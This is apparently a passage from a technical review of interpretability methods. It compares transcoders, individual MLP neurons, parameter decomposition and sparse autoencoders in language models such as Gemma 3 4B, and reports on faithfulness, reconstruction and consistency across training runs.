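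| The 63 well-aligned latents | 75.2% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |

According to the main text, removing neuron-aligned latents lowered accuracy to 30.6%, but the detailed results show that removing those 63 latents alone lowered it only to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. Each group probably compensates when the other is removed, in which case the 24 carry information about addition that the neuron-aligned latents don't fully cover.

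The other behaviour is tracking how many characters have appeared on a line, which helps a model predict line breaks. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight latents that responded most clearly to a particular position followed the same pattern as a single neuron. But across all layers, only 27 of the 142 latents that passed a looser filter were neuron-aligned.

### The case for using neurons directly

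If the most faithful latents are copies of neurons, it may be simpler to study the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite two earlier results that support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, in some settings, circuits built from neurons are as sparse and faithful as those built from learned latents. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye et al., 2025) found that neurons with a threshold can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

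Shabalin and Piotrowski turned each MLP into a kind of transcoder by keeping only its $k$ most active neurons on each token. By itself this works badly. On Gemma 3 4B the FVU was above 1, which is worse than giving the average output every time. They then trained a linear map to correct the result:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + b$$

Here $y_k$ is the output of the $k$ neurons. The map changes each neuron's output vector from $v_j$ to $W_{\text{recon}}\,v_j$, so the neurons are still the units to interpret. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions than with transcoders, although the FVU was still much higher than the transcoders'. The same pattern appeared in the other models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

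That may be true, but the comparison favours neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on KL divergence itself, while transcoder training usually targets only the output of one layer. They don't report a transcoder with the same kind of correction, so it isn't clear how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the training objective.

In a test of readability, a language model read ten passages for each of two units and decided which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but fell behind when the passages came from the whole range of activation strengths. A neuron's weaker activations are harder to explain, which limits an explanation based on its top examples.

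Shabalin and Piotrowski also used neurons to find what drives expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. In the test conversations, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced a circuit, had a language model choose 41 relevant neurons, and multiplied those neurons' output vectors by −4. The share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. They didn't try the same edit with transcoder latents, so the result shows that neurons are usable but not whether latents would work better.

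### What transcoders add

Transcoders do better than neurons with very specific concepts. In the earlier Gemma 3 4B experiment with two-word phrases, the top example for the best transcoder latent usually contained the phrase, while the top example for the best neuron almost never did. These probes used the first six layers, where few active latents copy neurons. Probes limited to one unit scored between 0.96 and 0.99 with transcoders and between 0.85 and 0.89 with neurons, which is a good reason to use a transcoder when studying early layers.

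This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen3 4B, a transcoder trained with a Matryoshka loss found a latent for the phrase 21.7% of the time, compared with only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder with similar probing scores. Neurons may also do better in mixture-of-experts models, which split the MLP into many small networks and use a few of them on each token. In Gemma 4 26B, neurons from these small networks matched the phrase 20.1% of the time.

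Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One is active on "red" but also on "transparent", another on many colours, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders had latents whose strongest examples were only the word "red". The decoder vector of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors:

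$$d \approx 0.68\,v_{5039} + 0.38\,v_{7405} + 0.15\,v_{10100} + 0.09\,v_{4137}$$

This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the latent's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Here the transcoder seems to have combined several polysemantic neurons into a unit with one meaning, as supporters of transcoders hope. But this is one prompt, and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer instead had a copy of the first neuron that was active on both "red" and "transparent".

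Many other latents may also be combinations of neurons. In a typical transcoder for this layer, when a latent was active, the neuron closest to it was among the 128 most active neurons about 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The latents without a close match are therefore unlikely to be just noise, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the phrases and colours that these latents pick out.

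The study covers only base models and mostly English text. Its main results come from dense models, and many of the detailed experiments use a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. The finding that transcoders contain many copies of neurons is the best supported, since it appears in three model families. The claim that we learn little about the MLP from the remaining latents has much weaker support, because it depends on derivatives and on how the transcoder was trained.

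### Splitting up the weights

Another approach avoids imitation by dividing the model's own weights into pieces. In parameter decomposition, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank 1:

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads the input along one vector, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A second network predicts how important each piece is on each token, and training favours having few important pieces per token. Training also requires the model's predictions to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is partly or fully removed. Checking every combination is impossible, so the method tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

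Pieces that add up to the real weights can still be a misleading way to divide them. In the toy MLP, the first neuron has input weights $(1, 1)$, which can be split into $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. If $x_1 = x_2$ on all the training data, the second piece always contributes zero, so the method could treat it as unimportant everywhere. An explanation would then use only $x_1$, just like the transcoder's. Unlike the transcoder, though, the decomposition still contains the second piece, so at $(1, 0)$ the two pieces contribute 2 and −1 and together give the correct output.

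Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and an ungated MLP in each layer. The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important on each token. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when they removed random amounts of the unimportant pieces, and to 2.94 when they removed all of them. A 20-step search for damaging removals gave a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search gave 25. Many of the "unimportant" pieces were therefore safe to remove only in combinations that had not been chosen to cause damage.

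Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. Parameter decomposition raised the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units or the parameters in them. But it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. They call this comparison arguably unfair, so they also trained transcoders on the final predictions.

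### Three ways to replace the MLPs

There is more than one way to test a set of transcoders in a model with several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues used three:

- Replace every MLP and let each transcoder read the altered residual stream, including the errors of the transcoders before it.
- Replace every MLP but give each transcoder the clean input that the original model would have given it.
- Replace one MLP at a time.

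Transcoders that had learned what each MLP does should give similar results in all three cases. The table shows how much the loss rose when the test matched the training method and when it didn't.

| Trained with | Loss increase, same test | Loss increase, different test |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with altered inputs |
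| One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

These figures are for single-layer transcoders, but cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests. The best transcoders therefore beat it when the test matched their training but did much worse when it didn't.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that transcoders trained together can learn to correct one another's errors. For example, if the first transcoder always makes a feature too weak, the second can learn to add the missing part, even though the second MLP doesn't do this. The pair then predicts well as long as the first error is present. This is another case where transcoders produce the right output through a different mechanism from the MLPs', and a single loss figure can't reveal it.

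The result shows a risk of training on the final predictions. It applies less directly to most published transcoders, which learn each layer's output separately and so are not trained to correct earlier errors. Errors can still accumulate across their layers. In Dunefsky and colleagues' study of citation latents, replacing all the earlier MLPs with transcoders reduced one latent's activation by more than half. Papers that report a loss increase should therefore state which of the three tests they used.

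Standard transcoders were also more consistent between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method with two seeds and averaged the cosine similarity between each unit and its best match in the other run. Transcoders trained on each layer's output scored 0.81, while the two vectors in each weight piece scored 0.48 and 0.52. Transcoders trained on the final predictions scored 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and they care more about mechanistic faithfulness than agreement between seeds.

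Differences in method may explain why the figure of 0.81 seems to conflict with the instability that Shabalin and Piotrowski found. They counted latents above a threshold instead of averaging, and they used much larger dictionaries. In their experiments, the share of latents that recurred fell from about 30% with 32,000 latents to 2% with a million.

Parameter decomposition was also less prone to splitting one feature into several. When given eight times as many units, it used about the same number as before, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra latents. This is promising, but the evidence comes from very small models. The method hasn't yet been shown to work on a model the size of Gemma 3 4B, for which transcoders are already available at every layer.

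### SAEs and JSAEs

An SAE isn't trained to reproduce the MLP's computation, so it can't learn the wrong mechanism in the way a transcoder can. But SAEs trained on the MLP's output do copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with different seeds and 262,144 latents each, and compared both the encoder and decoder vectors with the neurons' output vectors. At a lower threshold of 0.5, 4.4% of the latents matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19% of activations. About 83% of the matching latents also appeared in the SAE trained with the other seed, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

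Much of the agreement between output SAEs may therefore come from neurons too, though the evidence is from one layer and one pair of SAEs. The result doesn't extend to SAEs on the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of attention and all earlier layers.

Neither study tested JSAEs. Comparing Jacobians would reveal little about a JSAE, because its links are computed from the real MLP. But its Jacobian sparsity penalty may favor latents that copy individual neurons. The link between input latent $j$ and output latent $i$ is a sum over neurons, and each neuron's term is proportional to $e_i \cdot v_l$, where $e_i$ is the output latent's encoder vector and $v_l$ is neuron $l$'s output vector. If $e_i$ aligns with one neuron's output vector and is nearly perpendicular to the others, the other neurons' terms are close to zero. The output latent then depends almost entirely on the input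 latents that affect that one neuron, which is an easy way to make the Jacobian sparse.

Researchers could check this by comparing the output latents of the existing JSAEs for Pythia with the neurons' output vectors. If most of the latents with few links were copies of neurons, the sparse connections would still be real. But they would describe how individual neurons depend on their inputs, which researchers could also study without training a JSAE.
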